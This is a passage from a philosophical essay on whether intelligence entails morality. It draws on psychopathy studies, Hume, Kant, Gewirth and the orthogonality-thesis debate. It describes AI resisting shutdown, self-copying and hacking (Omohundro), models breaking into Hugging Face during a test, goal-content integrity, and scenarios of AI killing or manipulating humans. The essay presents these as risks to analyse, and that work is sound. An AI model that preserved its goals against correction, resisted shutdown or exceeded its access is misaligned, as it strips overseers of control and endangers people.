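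Other studies raise doubts about what causes the errors. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* (2013) compared violent offenders, with and without psychopathy, to non-offenders. Both groups of offenders tended to make more errors, though the overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). If the tendency is real, it may have more to do with violent offending than with psychopathy. *The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and Passive Avoidance Learning* (Epstein, Poythress and Brandon) did find more errors among people with higher psychopathy scores, but differences in intelligence confounded the result.

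In *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015) combined 94 samples (7,340 participants) from studies of how well people adjust after settling into one way of responding. Psychopathy correlated 0.20 with difficulty in adjusting. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true correlation is probably lower. Even at 0.20, many psychopaths would adjust better than the average person.

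The psychopath argument would be stronger if only the impulsive traits impaired people's decisions and coldness did not. *Psychopathy and Decision-Making* (2019) reports this pattern for offenders on a gambling task. Antisocial traits were associated with worse choices (−0.35), while egocentricity and callousness were not significantly related to choices. But Smith and Lilienfeld found that both dimensions of psychopathy were associated with the difficulty in adjusting, so the question remains open.

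Judging psychopaths by their whole lives also requires assuming what their goals are, as Cleckley acknowledged when he wrote of what one might *presume* to be the psychopath's ends. Suppose a man steals a car on Friday, drives it all weekend and goes to jail on Monday. He has done badly if he wanted a comfortable life, but quite well if he only wanted to drive the car that weekend. He may resemble Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, though his indifference extends to nearly everything after Sunday. The laboratory tasks largely avoid this difficulty because the card players presumably wanted the chips they lost.

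### Knowing right from wrong

The argument claims that psychopaths lack moral motivation, which is different from not knowing what is wrong. In a 1995 study, the psychologist James Blair tested ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals, using a method from research on children. Even young children distinguish moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventional ones, such as the rule against talking in class. They say that talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong even if the teacher allowed it.

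Blair expected the psychopaths to treat both kinds of rule as conventions. Instead, they insisted that nearly everything on the list would stay wrong even if someone in authority allowed it. They also mentioned the victim's suffering less often than the other patients did when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair took the failure to draw the distinction as a sign of impaired moral understanding, but suspected that the men condemned everything because they wanted to seem reformed. This makes the result hard to interpret, because a man who hopes for release has good reason to condemn even talking in class, whether or not he understands the distinction.

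In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl published a version of the test that removed this temptation. They told 109 prisoners how many of the listed acts other people had judged wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked the prisoners to pick out those acts, so condemning everything no longer helped. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but some of the component scores and IQ did. The researchers concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

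Later summaries fit that conclusion fairly well. In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld pooled data on 4,376 people and found only a small relation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment. Rubim's University of Chicago master's thesis contrasts Blair's view with a 2010 study by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, according to which psychopaths understand moral distinctions but do not care about them.

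So high scorers seem to have most of the moral competence that other people do. A test that asks people to sort acts into right and wrong can't show whether they lack moral motivation. The evidence that high scorers lack this motivation comes mainly from their life histories and from clinicians' ratings of their remorse and empathy. This is decent evidence about people who score high on those items, but weaker evidence about people who only have a high total score.

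### Bad choices and bad reasoning

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that psychopaths are evidence against moral rationalism, the view associated with Kant that reason requires us to be moral. He says psychopaths reason about as well as other people but lack feeling and have defective moral judgment. He infers that moral judgment depends on emotion in a way that rationalists cannot explain. His argument relies on Blair's finding, so the 2012 study weakens it.

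Philosophers who offer the psychopath as a real "rational amoralist" need psychopaths to have a sound moral understanding, whereas Nichols needs that understanding to be defective. It is a little suspicious that both sides use the same group of prisoners as evidence. But both assume that psychopaths are rational, which Jeanette Kennett and Heidi Maibom dispute.

Maibom relies on a principle from Kant that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power. A psychopath in the laboratory wants to win money, but he keeps responding to stimuli that cost him money. Maibom concludes that he doesn't will the necessary means to his own end, and so is irrational by a non-moral standard. Kennett makes a broader case from the way psychopaths live. They neglect their own future interests almost as readily as other people's, and she takes this to mean that they barely respond to reasons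 at all, beyond what attracts them at the moment. If she and Maibom are right, the psychopath is not a counterexample to rationalism, since he is irrational as well as immoral, and his irrationality may explain his immorality.

Jurjako and Malatesti reply that a means is in someone's power only if he has the relevant information. In an example they borrow from Bernard Williams, someone orders a gin and tonic, receives a glass of petroleum and drinks it. He is mistaken about the drink, and nobody would call this a failure to reason from ends to means. They also imagine a color-blind person who must stop responding to one color and start responding to another. He will do worse than other people, but it would be odd to call him irrational.

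They think psychopaths are in a similar position, because both leading explanations attribute the laboratory results to a fault in how psychopaths take in information. On one explanation, psychopaths fail to shift attention from the reward they are pursuing to signs that the situation has changed. On the other, a dysfunction in the amygdala and connected parts of the brain keeps them from registering bad outcomes as bad. On either explanation, a psychopath playing the card game does not notice that the cards have become unfavorable.

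An obvious objection is that psychopaths do notice the information when somebody makes them pause, so it must be available to them. Jurjako and Malatesti answer that deliberate and automatic attention use different mechanisms, and that success with one doesn't show that the other works. This is plausible, but one could say something similar in defense of anyone who acts rashly. Most people notice more when they slow down, and we still criticize them for not doing so. Jurjako and Malatesti say only that the experiments leave undecided whether psychopaths are rational. In another paper, on legal responsibility, they argue that the neuropsychological data do not show rational incapacities that appear across contexts.

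Their defence may succeed against Maibom but do little to help the psychopath argument. Maibom asks whether psychopaths adopt the means that they can see. The goal-achievement definition is about whether an agent gets what it wants, and a player who misses the warning signs loses his chips whether or not he counts as irrational. Bostrom includes skill at prediction in instrumental rationality, and failing to see that the odds have changed is a failure of prediction. On that definition, the errors count against a psychopath's intelligence. But they are modest, vary a lot from person to person and mostly go away when he has a moment to think, which limits the damage.

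### Psychopaths outside prison

The better place to look for a real case of immoral intelligence is outside prisons, where Nerantzi finds her "subclinical" psychopaths. Silverio, Lyons and Burton (2023), in *Dangerously Intelligent*, state that callous and unemotional people tend to do well in education and careers, whereas the impulsive kind of psychopathy is associated with crime. Michels, however, finds no convincing evidence that people with such traits are "getting ahead". A person who tries to manipulate others is not necessarily good at it.

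In 2010 Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare studied 203 corporate professionals whose companies had picked them for management training. Those with more psychopathic traits got better ratings from their companies for communication, creativity and strategic thinking, but worse ratings for management skill, teamwork and overall accomplishment. They looked more capable than they were, which is a useful skill but not a general ability to achieve goals.

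A 2001 study by Sharon Ishikawa, Adrian Raine and colleagues comes closer to supporting the argument. They recruited people from temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles and found 13 psychopaths without criminal convictions and 16 with them. The researchers called the unconvicted men "successful", though these men were looking for temporary work and their success meant little more than staying out of jail. They did better than the convicted men on a test of mental flexibility, but their hearts also reacted more strongly to stress. If that reaction helps keep them out of trouble, they may be more capable partly because their emotional deficit is smaller.

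A faster heart rate is not the same as a conscience, and thirteen men is a small sample, so the study does not show that the able psychopaths are the ones with some conscience left. It does show why one cannot simply combine the two premises. Still, the weak correlations make it likely that some able people have lacked a conscience. If coldness and intelligence are almost unrelated, then among millions of cold people a fair number should be very intelligent, and prison studies will have missed most of them.

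### The sensible knave and the amoralist

The argument concludes only that immoral intelligence is possible, so perhaps an imaginary case is enough. David Hume described one in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is a good general rule and follows it nearly all the time. He keeps his reputation and cheats only when the gain is large and nobody will find out.

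Unlike Cleckley's patients, Hume's knave looks ahead, controls himself and stops while he is winning, but Hume gave him these traits by stipulation. Hume admitted that if a man feels no reluctance to cheat, it is hard to find an argument that would convince him. But he also predicted that real knaves would come to grief. They intend to cheat in moderation, then give in to a great temptation and lose their reputation for good. This fits the man who cannot stop playing cards fairly well. However, the prediction depends on human weakness, and a knave with perfect self-control would escape it.

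In *Morality* (1972), Bernard Williams describes an amoralist who is indifferent to moral considerations and asks why he should do anything that morality requires. Williams points out that to be consistent, the amoralist must give up some things he might like to keep, such as the feeling that people wrong him when they treat him as he treats them. He may still feel some affection, like a film gangster who is ruthless in business but loves his mother. Such a man already knows what it is to care about another person's needs, and Williams thinks his sympathy could grow from there. Someone who cared about no one else's needs would be a psychopath, and Williams sees no point in trying to argue him into morality.

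The knave is a better example for the psychopath argument, since Hume stipulates both his prudence and his willingness to cheat. His story seems to contain no contradiction, which is enough to show that the goal-achievement definition allows immoral intelligence. But using him means giving up the argument's clinical support, because psychiatrists have studied psychopaths for decades, while the knave is Hume's invention. An invented case can't show how often able agents are immoral, or whether something about the way minds develop tends to prevent it.

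### Comparing AI systems to psychopaths

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro likened machines that pursue resources without explicit goals to restrain them to human sociopaths. Without special precautions, he wrote, such a machine would resist being switched off, break into other computers and copy itself without regard for anyone's safety, because these actions help with almost any goal. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, called this picture the "Gobbling Psychopath" and rejected it, saying it came from the assumption that every AI will reason by rigid logic from explicit goal statements. He favored designs in which very many weak constraints jointly shape the system's goals, so that no single badly worded goal can control its behavior. He cited the roughly seven billion human beings as proof that such minds exist, but some of them are psychopaths, which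 weakens this evidence.

Mind Matters' *All AI’s Are Psychopaths*, by the software architect Brendan Dixon, compares AI to psychopaths for a different reason. Dixon describes a psychopath as someone who cannot understand the implications of moral choices, and says that AI systems cannot understand them either because they have no grasp of cause and effect. The evidence from prisoners suggests that he is wrong about psychopaths, since they seem to know what other people consider wrong. His account also implies that more understanding would solve the problem, but the knave already has that understanding. Nerantzi's description of AI as amoral yet rational avoids this mistake because it places the fault in what the system cares about.

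The comparison returned to the newspapers in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. A Los Angeles Times column compared their conduct with the traits of a psychopath: law-breaking, deceit, recklessness and lack of remorse. Stuart Russell told the columnist that AI companies were in effect admitting that they had no solution to the control problem and would spend trillions on "all-powerful psychopaths" anyway. He said the models wanted to pass the test and did not care what damage they caused, but he did not think they wanted to harm Hugging Face. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, added that a system can be dangerous without malice.

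Psychopaths resemble Omohundro's machine in their indifference to other people, but the rest of the clinical picture fits it badly. High scorers on Hare's checklist are often impulsive, and many of them are in prison because of it. Omohundro's machine does whatever serves its goal, including waiting. So a psychopathic machine won't necessarily give itself away early through a rash act, the way Hume expected knaves to, though it could be impulsive if its training rewarded quick results over careful ones.

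A machine also need not share the psychopath's emotional deficit. His emotions are shallow by human standards, but he still gets bored, enjoys excitement and wants money and admiration, and much of the harm he does comes from those wants. A machine might do equal harm with no such feelings at all. Russell's example in the column is a car that runs over schoolchildren after somebody tells it to reach the airport as fast as possible but doesn't tell it to obey the traffic laws. A man who drove like that would lack something most drivers have, but the car is no different from other cars, and understanding psychopaths would not help anyone fix it.

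## Whether a rational agent must be moral

Hume could find no argument that would persuade his sensible knave to be honest. The strict form of the production claim is that there is such an argument, and that every sufficiently intelligent agent would find it and act on it. If that is true, the definition of intelligence doesn't need to include morality. One could define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and still expect the most intelligent agents to be moral, just as one can define marathon runners by the distance they run and still expect them to be fit. Whether the claim is true depends on what reason can do.

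### Hume and Kant

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason can show us what is true and what causes what, but never moves us by itself. Someone who learns that the bakery shuts at five will hurry only if he wants bread. Hume allowed that we may loosely call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, such as mistaking a coil of rope for a snake, or if it leads someone to choose means that won't work. Otherwise he thought no desire was contrary to reason, not even a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratch on one's finger.

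Hume thought nearly everyone has some sympathy for others, and that morality grows out of such feelings. But on his view, an agent that lacked those feelings could not acquire them by reasoning better. Armstrong calls the orthogonality thesis analogous to Hume's view but narrower, because it concerns only intelligence and final goals, not reason and morality in general.

Kant disagreed. In the *Groundwork* (1785) he distinguished two kinds of command. A hypothetical imperative applies only to people who have a certain goal, such as "leave at eight if you want to catch the train." A categorical imperative applies to people whatever their goals are, and Kant thought that reason alone gives us one: act only on a principle that you could will everyone to follow. He imagined a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such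 promises, and the man would get no loan. So he cannot consistently will that everyone act as he does.

The knave can easily reply that he doesn't will that everyone act as he does. He wants other people to keep their promises so that he can profit from breaking his, and he can want this without contradicting himself. A Kantian has to show that reason forbids people to make exceptions of themselves, which is what the knave disputes.

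*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) attributes to Kant the view that more rational or intelligent agents have both better moral insight and more motivation to act on it. Kant would probably have accepted this about reason, but not about intelligence defined as skill in achieving goals. He opens the *Groundwork* by warning that talents such as understanding and wit can do great harm in someone with a bad will, and adds that coolness makes a scoundrel more dangerous. His view therefore gives little support to the hope that skill in achieving goals will make a machine good.

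### Gewirth's argument

Alan Gewirth tried to do better in *Reason and Morality* (1978) by starting from something that no agent can sensibly deny, namely that it acts for purposes. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, summarises the main steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. I do something voluntarily, for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, in whatever sense I give the word.
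3. I need freedom and well-being in order to act for any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are goods that I must have.
5. So I have a right to my freedom and well-being.
6. So other agents have a right to theirs.
7. So every agent has this right.

A burglar breaks into a house for money, which he thinks is worth having. He couldn't burgle houses, or do much else, if someone locked him up or starved him, so he has to value his own liberty and health. There is little to dispute so far. Gewirth then argues that the burglar must claim his liberty as a right, which means that other people ought not to take it from him. But his only basis for this claim is that he is an agent with purposes, and the woman who owns the house is one too. He must therefore grant her the same right, which burglary violates.

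The problem is in the two steps the argument takes from "I must have this" to "others have a right to it". One step is from needing something to having a right to it. A chess player needs to protect her king, but her opponent does nothing wrong by attacking it. Similarly, the burglar can say that he needs his freedom and will fight to keep it, without saying that the police ought to leave him alone. Kornai uses the term "adeontic" for the view that there are no such rights or "oughts" at all.

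Gewirth's other step is from the burglar's right to everyone's. Someone who rejects this step claims rights for himself and denies them to everyone else, a viewpoint Kornai calls "amoralistic". Gewirth's argument is stronger here. If the burglar claims a right *because* he is an agent, he contradicts himself when he denies it to another agent. But a burglar who never claimed a right has none to extend to others. Consistency requires him to accept only that the householder also needs her freedom and will fight to keep it, and he can accept that and still break into her house.

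Gewirth's defenders can answer that an agent that needs its freedom must oppose interference, and that opposing interference means believing that others ought not to interfere. This is hard to accept, because a chess player opposes every threat to her king without believing that her opponent ought to stop.

Gewirth anticipated objections of both kinds and spent much of his 380-page argument answering them, so a short refutation may well have missed something. Some of his critics were not much more thorough. The philosopher Kai Nielsen, whom Kornai quotes, wrote that Gewirth's central thesis "just has to be wrong" and that the task is to find the mistake. E. J. Bond, another critic, objected that Gewirth turns wickedness into a kind of intellectual incompetence. Kornai replies that this is the point, because more competent machines would then restrain less competent ones from doing wicked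 things.

### Kornai's proposal for machines

Kornai wants to turn Gewirth's argument into a formal proof that a computer can check. No machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its intelligence or goals and however often it rewrites its own code. He hopes that a proof of Gewirth's conclusion would bind machines in the same way. People could then trust a machine with their lives without knowing its goals, as long as it acted voluntarily and could follow the proof. He says an error-free version of the argument would override the orthogonality thesis for such machines. He did not produce the proof, and he lists several obstacles to it, such as the lack of a logic that deals well with persistent intentions.

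The comparison with geometry seems to fail even if somebody produces the proof. A machine can't square the circle whether or not it accepts the theorem, but it could still violate people's rights after a proof that it ought to respect them. The proof would only mean that it couldn't deny those rights without contradicting itself, and agents can live with inconsistency. Kornai acknowledges this. He cites Robert Nozick's remark that someone who doesn't mind being called irrational can skip away happily with his old beliefs, and he observes that people spend much of their lives contradicting themselves.

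His solution is that machines that accept the argument might restrain those that don't. This requires a further theorem that no system of reasoning can outperform the one used in the proof unless it also yields Gewirth's conclusion. Moral machines would then have an evolutionary advantage over the rest. He calls his remarks on this speculative, and it is hard to see why a machine would lose a contest for resources just because it had not worked through a proof about rights.

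A machine that respected the rights of all agents might still not count human beings as agents. Few people hesitate to poison termites, and a machine much more intelligent than us might regard us the same way. Kornai suggests building in an ability to recognise agents, or finding a proof that agents ought to equip themselves with one. He also mentions a cautious rule of treating anything that looks and acts like an agent as one. These are sensible precautions, but the built-in ability and the cautious rule would come from the designers, not from the machine's intelligence.

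### Judging one's own goals

People don't only pursue goals. They also ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, and sometimes give them up. If intelligence includes this ability, a very intelligent machine might improve its goals without any proof about rights. Müller and Cannon use this thought against the usual argument that AI might cause human extinction, which they reconstruct as follows:

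1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon object that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. Premise 1 concerns general intelligence, since a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Premise 2 concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal. They think that each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but that the conclusion doesn't follow from the two together. Premise 2 would be doubtful if it were about general intelligence, because people can reflect on their goals and a superintelligence presumably could too.

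Müller and Cannon give the example of an adult who plays chess with a young child and lets the child win, because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. The adult might also stop playing to deal with something more important. An ordinary chess program can do neither, since it has no information about anything except chess. They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering which battles matter. The chess player is the better example, because the general may give up a battle but still aims to win the war, so she has changed only an instrumental goal.

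Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved version of the program AlphaGo whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. To threaten humanity, it would have to be able to think about more than Go. Those who fear such a machine expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They apparently don't expect it to realise that stabbing people hurts them and is therefore best avoided, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon say this limit on its thinking seems arbitrary.

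Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine could consider every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, since a superintelligence can by definition consider any question that people can, but it need not reach the same answers. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon consists of green cheese, because the claim is false. One thought on the list is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won, this is false, because the number of games won is one of the things held equal. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the claim may well be true, but the machine can accept it without changing its plans, because it cares about Go.

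In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) similarly argues that the orthogonality thesis is only that a superintelligence might not want to do what it ought to do, even if it knew exactly what that was and wrote the best ethics papers in the world. In this report's terms, Dung accepts that intelligence may bring moral competence but denies that it must bring moral motivation.

If Häggström and Dung are right, both premises can use "intelligence" in the same sense, to mean an ability that covers nearly every kind of thinking, including ethics. But Müller and Cannon have shown that premise 2 is not true by definition in this sense. Its defenders have to explain why an agent that can judge its own goals might keep a terrible one.

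### The paperclip maximiser

The usual example is an imaginary machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It becomes superintelligent and turns everything into paperclips, including people. Most people find this absurd, and many think anything so intelligent would notice that its goal was pointless.

Häggström imagines someone asking a machine whose goal is to maximize paperclips whether it would do better to preserve ecosystems. The machine needs a standard to compare the two goals, and since it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. If it expects keeping its goal to produce a trillion paperclips and switching to produce only a million, it will keep its goal. It might decide this even after reading all of moral philosophy and understanding it better than any human does.

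An agent usually has a reason to prevent its final goals from changing, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Bostrom calls the tendency to preserve them "goal-content integrity". Dung's own summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* gives the example of a football player who wants his team to win. If he came to want something else, he might join the other side and his team would be less likely to win, so the change would be bad by the standard of his present goal.

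The machine can change its goal, and in another of Häggström's stories it does. A still more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its code. If the maximiser refuses to adopt the captor's goal, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximiser rewrites its final goal because doing so will result in a mountain of paperclips rather than almost none.

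The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that another goal was worthier than making paperclips, and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine which did this would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, and then pursue that". This answer defends the theory too easily, because one could redescribe any machine's goal afterwards to fit whatever it did. Häggström later concedes that the answer is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

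Human beings are an awkward case for him because they seem to revise their final goals. A man who has lived for money may stop caring about it when his daughter is born, without first calculating whether this will make him richer. Häggström suggests that people are flexible partly because they are confused about what they want, whereas the machine knows its goals. Dung offers two other explanations. One is that people's true final goals are biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. But hunger strikers refuse food for the sake of a principle, so this explanation is doubtful. Dung's other explanation is that processes separate from reasoning may fix an AI system's goals, even if they don't fix ours.

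That seems more promising, and it makes the answer depend on how people build the machine. A machine that judges every change to itself by how many paperclips would result will usually keep its goal. One whose goals shift in response to what it reads and hears might give up paperclips for something better, but someone could also argue a kind machine of this type out of its kindness.

Müller and Cannon consider the reply that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation. They say that this reply would need its own support, and ask whether a superintelligent AI without motivation is possible and whether it would be dangerous. But the paperclip maximiser is motivated to make paperclips and lacks only moral motivation, so their questions about a machine with no motivation at all do not apply to it.

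Armstrong's argument for the orthogonality thesis avoids most of these difficulties. Suppose engineers can build an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. They could then connect it to an AI of human-level ability whose goal is to make paperclips. This AI would ask the oracle what different actions would lead to and choose the one that produced the most paperclips, so the combined system would pursue paperclips with superhuman skill. A human-level AI might come to doubt its goal, as people do, but engineers could replace it with a much simpler program that only asks the oracle which plan would produce the most paperclips and then carries it out. This program could not question whether paperclips matter. Anyone who thinks that high intelligence rules out such goals must hold either that nobody can build an oracle or that it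 would refuse to answer.

Müller and Cannon could reply that an oracle with such a simple program attached isn't generally intelligent, because it can't judge its own goal. That may be a reasonable use of the term, but it wouldn't make the machine any less dangerous. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and deny only that such an AI would be a superintelligence.

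The arguments above concern what is possible. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises writers for defending the claim that a hostile AI is possible in theory, then arguing as if they had shown something stronger, which makes such an AI seem more likely than it is. This criticism is fair, because the paperclip maximiser shows how a bad goal could survive reflection, but not how likely anyone is to build a machine that has one.

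### Machines that misread their instructions

Nobody wants a universe of paperclips, so a machine that produced one would presumably have misread its instructions. Loosemore argues that a truly intelligent machine would notice the mistake. He mainly criticises the "Maverick Nanny" scenario, in which a machine told to maximise human pleasure puts everybody on a dopamine drip. We would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this, he says, and it is odd to call a machine superintelligent if it has the same idea.

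The Nanny's programmers would object loudly to the drip. An intelligent machine would know that its concepts fit the world imperfectly, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it sometimes has to cut a line of reasoning short, so it should treat the objection as evidence of an error. A machine that answered "I don't care" would be treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing they aren't. Loosemore expects any machine with this contradiction in its design to discover it and rebuild itself to take much more of the context into account.

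He is right that an intelligent machine would revise its beliefs when people gave it good evidence against them, but it could do so and still have the wrong goal. The programmers' objection is evidence about what they meant, and its effect depends on what the machine's goal is. A machine whose goal is to do what they meant will treat the drip as a mistake and drop the plan. But if its goal is to maximise pleasure as its code measures pleasure, the drip is a success, and the objection is only evidence that the programmers may interfere.

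Loosemore quotes a reply of this kind from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a machine has only the desires its code gives it. He says people mistakenly imagine a ghost in the machine that reads the code and can decide not to follow it if the results look bad. If an office manager wanted ten boxes of paperclips but carelessly asked for as many as possible, the paperclip maximiser could understand exactly what he wanted, and even predict his reaction, but still have no reason to stop at ten.

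The two also disagree about "checking code", a part of the program that would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky thinks this is an extremely good idea but warns that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine instructed to ask first would rewire them before asking. An instruction to get permission before acting is different from an instruction to produce as much approval as possible, and a machine that properly followed the first would not rewire the programmers' brains.

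However, such a machine would be safer because it had a better instruction, not because it was more intelligent. It also would not have to be moral, since its programmers might not be.

### What would have to be true

If intelligence is to secure morality by way of moral knowledge, three conditions have to hold:

- Moral facts: some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. Philosophers call this view moral realism.
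- Discovery: any sufficiently intelligent agent finds out what the moral facts are.
- Motivation: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral facts acts on them. The related philosophical view, that moral judgments necessarily motivate, is moral internalism.

Häggström calls this combination of three conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He admits that if it holds, most of his reasoning about the paperclip maximiser fails, because the machine would learn that turning people into paperclips was wrong and would stop. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but thinks that nobody should assign the combination a probability of zero or one. Since it might fail, he concludes that the risk from superintelligent AI remains.

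Specialists disagree about two of the conditions. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent did so for internalism. If the same people answered both questions, between 7 and 41 percent favoured both views. Dung thinks that moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the share is probably well below 41 percent.

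Hume rejects the motivation condition because he thinks no belief moves anyone without a desire. Häggström's main doubt is about moral facts. Müller and Cannon suggest that someone who thinks no goal is better than another can't even discuss with an opponent whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is very sceptical about moral realism yet argues about ethics almost every day. He thinks Müller and Cannon assume moral realism without saying so, and their argument does seem to need all three conditions. Gewirth would derive the moral facts from agency itself, so that any agent could discover them by reasoning. Even if he succeeded, Kornai's worry about motivation would remain, because some agents may put up with contradictions.

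Dung grants, for the sake of argument, that there are moral facts, that a superintelligence could know them and that a strong form of internalism is true. He still denies that the superintelligence must be moral, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't deny that he could exist, but they say that when he calls lying wrong, he isn't sincerely judging it to be wrong, perhaps because he means only that other people call it wrong. They would say the same of a machine that declared killing to be wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, so their view doesn't rule out such a machine.

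If strong internalism is true, moral knowledge brings motivation, because nobody can truly know that killing is wrong without being moved by it. But intelligence alone would then not be enough to acquire that knowledge, since someone could be brilliant at every kind of reasoning and still lack the feeling or desire needed to sincerely judge that killing is wrong.

The motivation also has to be strong enough. A machine might be somewhat reluctant to kill but want paperclips much more. Bostrom makes this point when he explains why the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, he says, an agent could have other desires that override them, or could be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

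One historical argument that intelligent people discover moral truths is that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, whereas a large part of the German population did. Dung's summary credits this observation to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish, and the Nazis had driven them from their posts, so their departure is weak evidence of special moral insight. Armstrong's list of evil scientists also includes the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, both enthusiastic Nazis. At most, Aaronson's observation supports a correlation between intelligence and moral insight.

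Even if all three conditions held, a moral machine might not be safe for human beings. Häggström describes a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the moral truth is that everyone ought to maximise pleasure. A machine that knew this and acted on it would convert as much matter as possible into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would kill us all. Bostrom suggests leaving the Milky Way to humanity and using the rest of the accessible universe for pleasure, but a machine that cared only about doing what was best might not make this exception.

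The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested another way intelligence might bring morality with it. As Dung reports, Railton thinks that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, training a machine to solve a wide range of problems would tend to give it some moral sensitivity, which engineers might not be able to remove without damaging its other abilities. The machine could then become moral through training, without ever proving that it ought to be. Railton does not claim that every superintelligence would be moral, so his view is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

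Dung replies that training can make a system excellent at pursuing almost any reward, including the score in a video game. He admits that nobody knows whether this will hold for systems that can handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks. If only certain rewards can produce such broad ability, intelligence would limit an agent's goals to some extent, though those limits might have little to do with morality.

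## Definitions of intelligence that include morality

People who want intelligence and morality to go together can make morality part of the definition of intelligence, without having to show that one produces the other. The oldest model for this comes from Aristotle, who separated cleverness from practical wisdom in the *Nicomachean Ethics* in the fourth century BC.

Cleverness is the ability to find and carry out the steps that lead to an aim, whatever the aim. Aristotle calls it praiseworthy when the aim is noble and "mere smartness" when the aim is bad. Practical wisdom requires good aims as well as effective means. A pharmacist who works out the dose that will cure a patient may be no cleverer than one who works out an untraceable lethal dose, but only the first can be practically wise.

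Practical wisdom also requires cleverness, so a kind fool doesn't have it either. Aristotle says that children and animals have good natural dispositions, but that these do harm without reason, just as a strong man who can't see falls heavily. For example, a generous boy may poison his dog by sharing his chocolate with it.

Aristotle argues that bad people lack practical wisdom because reasoning about what to do starts from a view of what is best, and wickedness distorts that view. This fits a miser who has come to believe that money matters more than friends. It fits Madoff less well, if he knew all along that he was doing wrong. Aristotle could say that Madoff was "incontinent", his term for people who act against their better judgement, but a fraud that goes on for decades is hard to explain as weakness of will.

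Defenders of an inclusive definition can point out that Aristotle counts practical wisdom (*phronesis*) as an excellence of the intellect, so on his view a wicked person thinks badly as well as behaving badly. Terence Irwin's 1985 translation renders *phronesis* as "intelligence", though he changed it to "prudence" in the second edition.

Defenders of separate names can also cite Aristotle. He needed a word, "cleverness," for the ability that good and bad people share, because it is part of practical wisdom. Cleverness is close to the goal-achievement definition, and his practically wise person is close to a morally integrated system. Nothing he wrote settles whether the English word "intelligence" should mean cleverness or practical wisdom.

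Practical wisdom also sets a very high standard. Aristotle says that anyone who has it has all the virtues, so a brave and generous woman who cheats on her taxes lacks it. If "intelligent" meant "practically wise", hardly anybody would be intelligent, and the word would do little to distinguish one person or machine from another.

### Moral intelligence in psychology

In the 1980s the psychologist Howard Gardner argued that people have several intelligences, including musical and bodily ones, and some of his readers wanted him to add a moral one. He declined in *Intelligence Reframed* (1999) because he thought that people can put any intelligence to good or bad use, and that morality has more to do with character. The poet Goethe and the Nazi propagandist Goebbels, for example, were both masters of German. Even what Gardner calls interpersonal intelligence, the ability to understand other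 people, is as useful to a con man as to a nurse.

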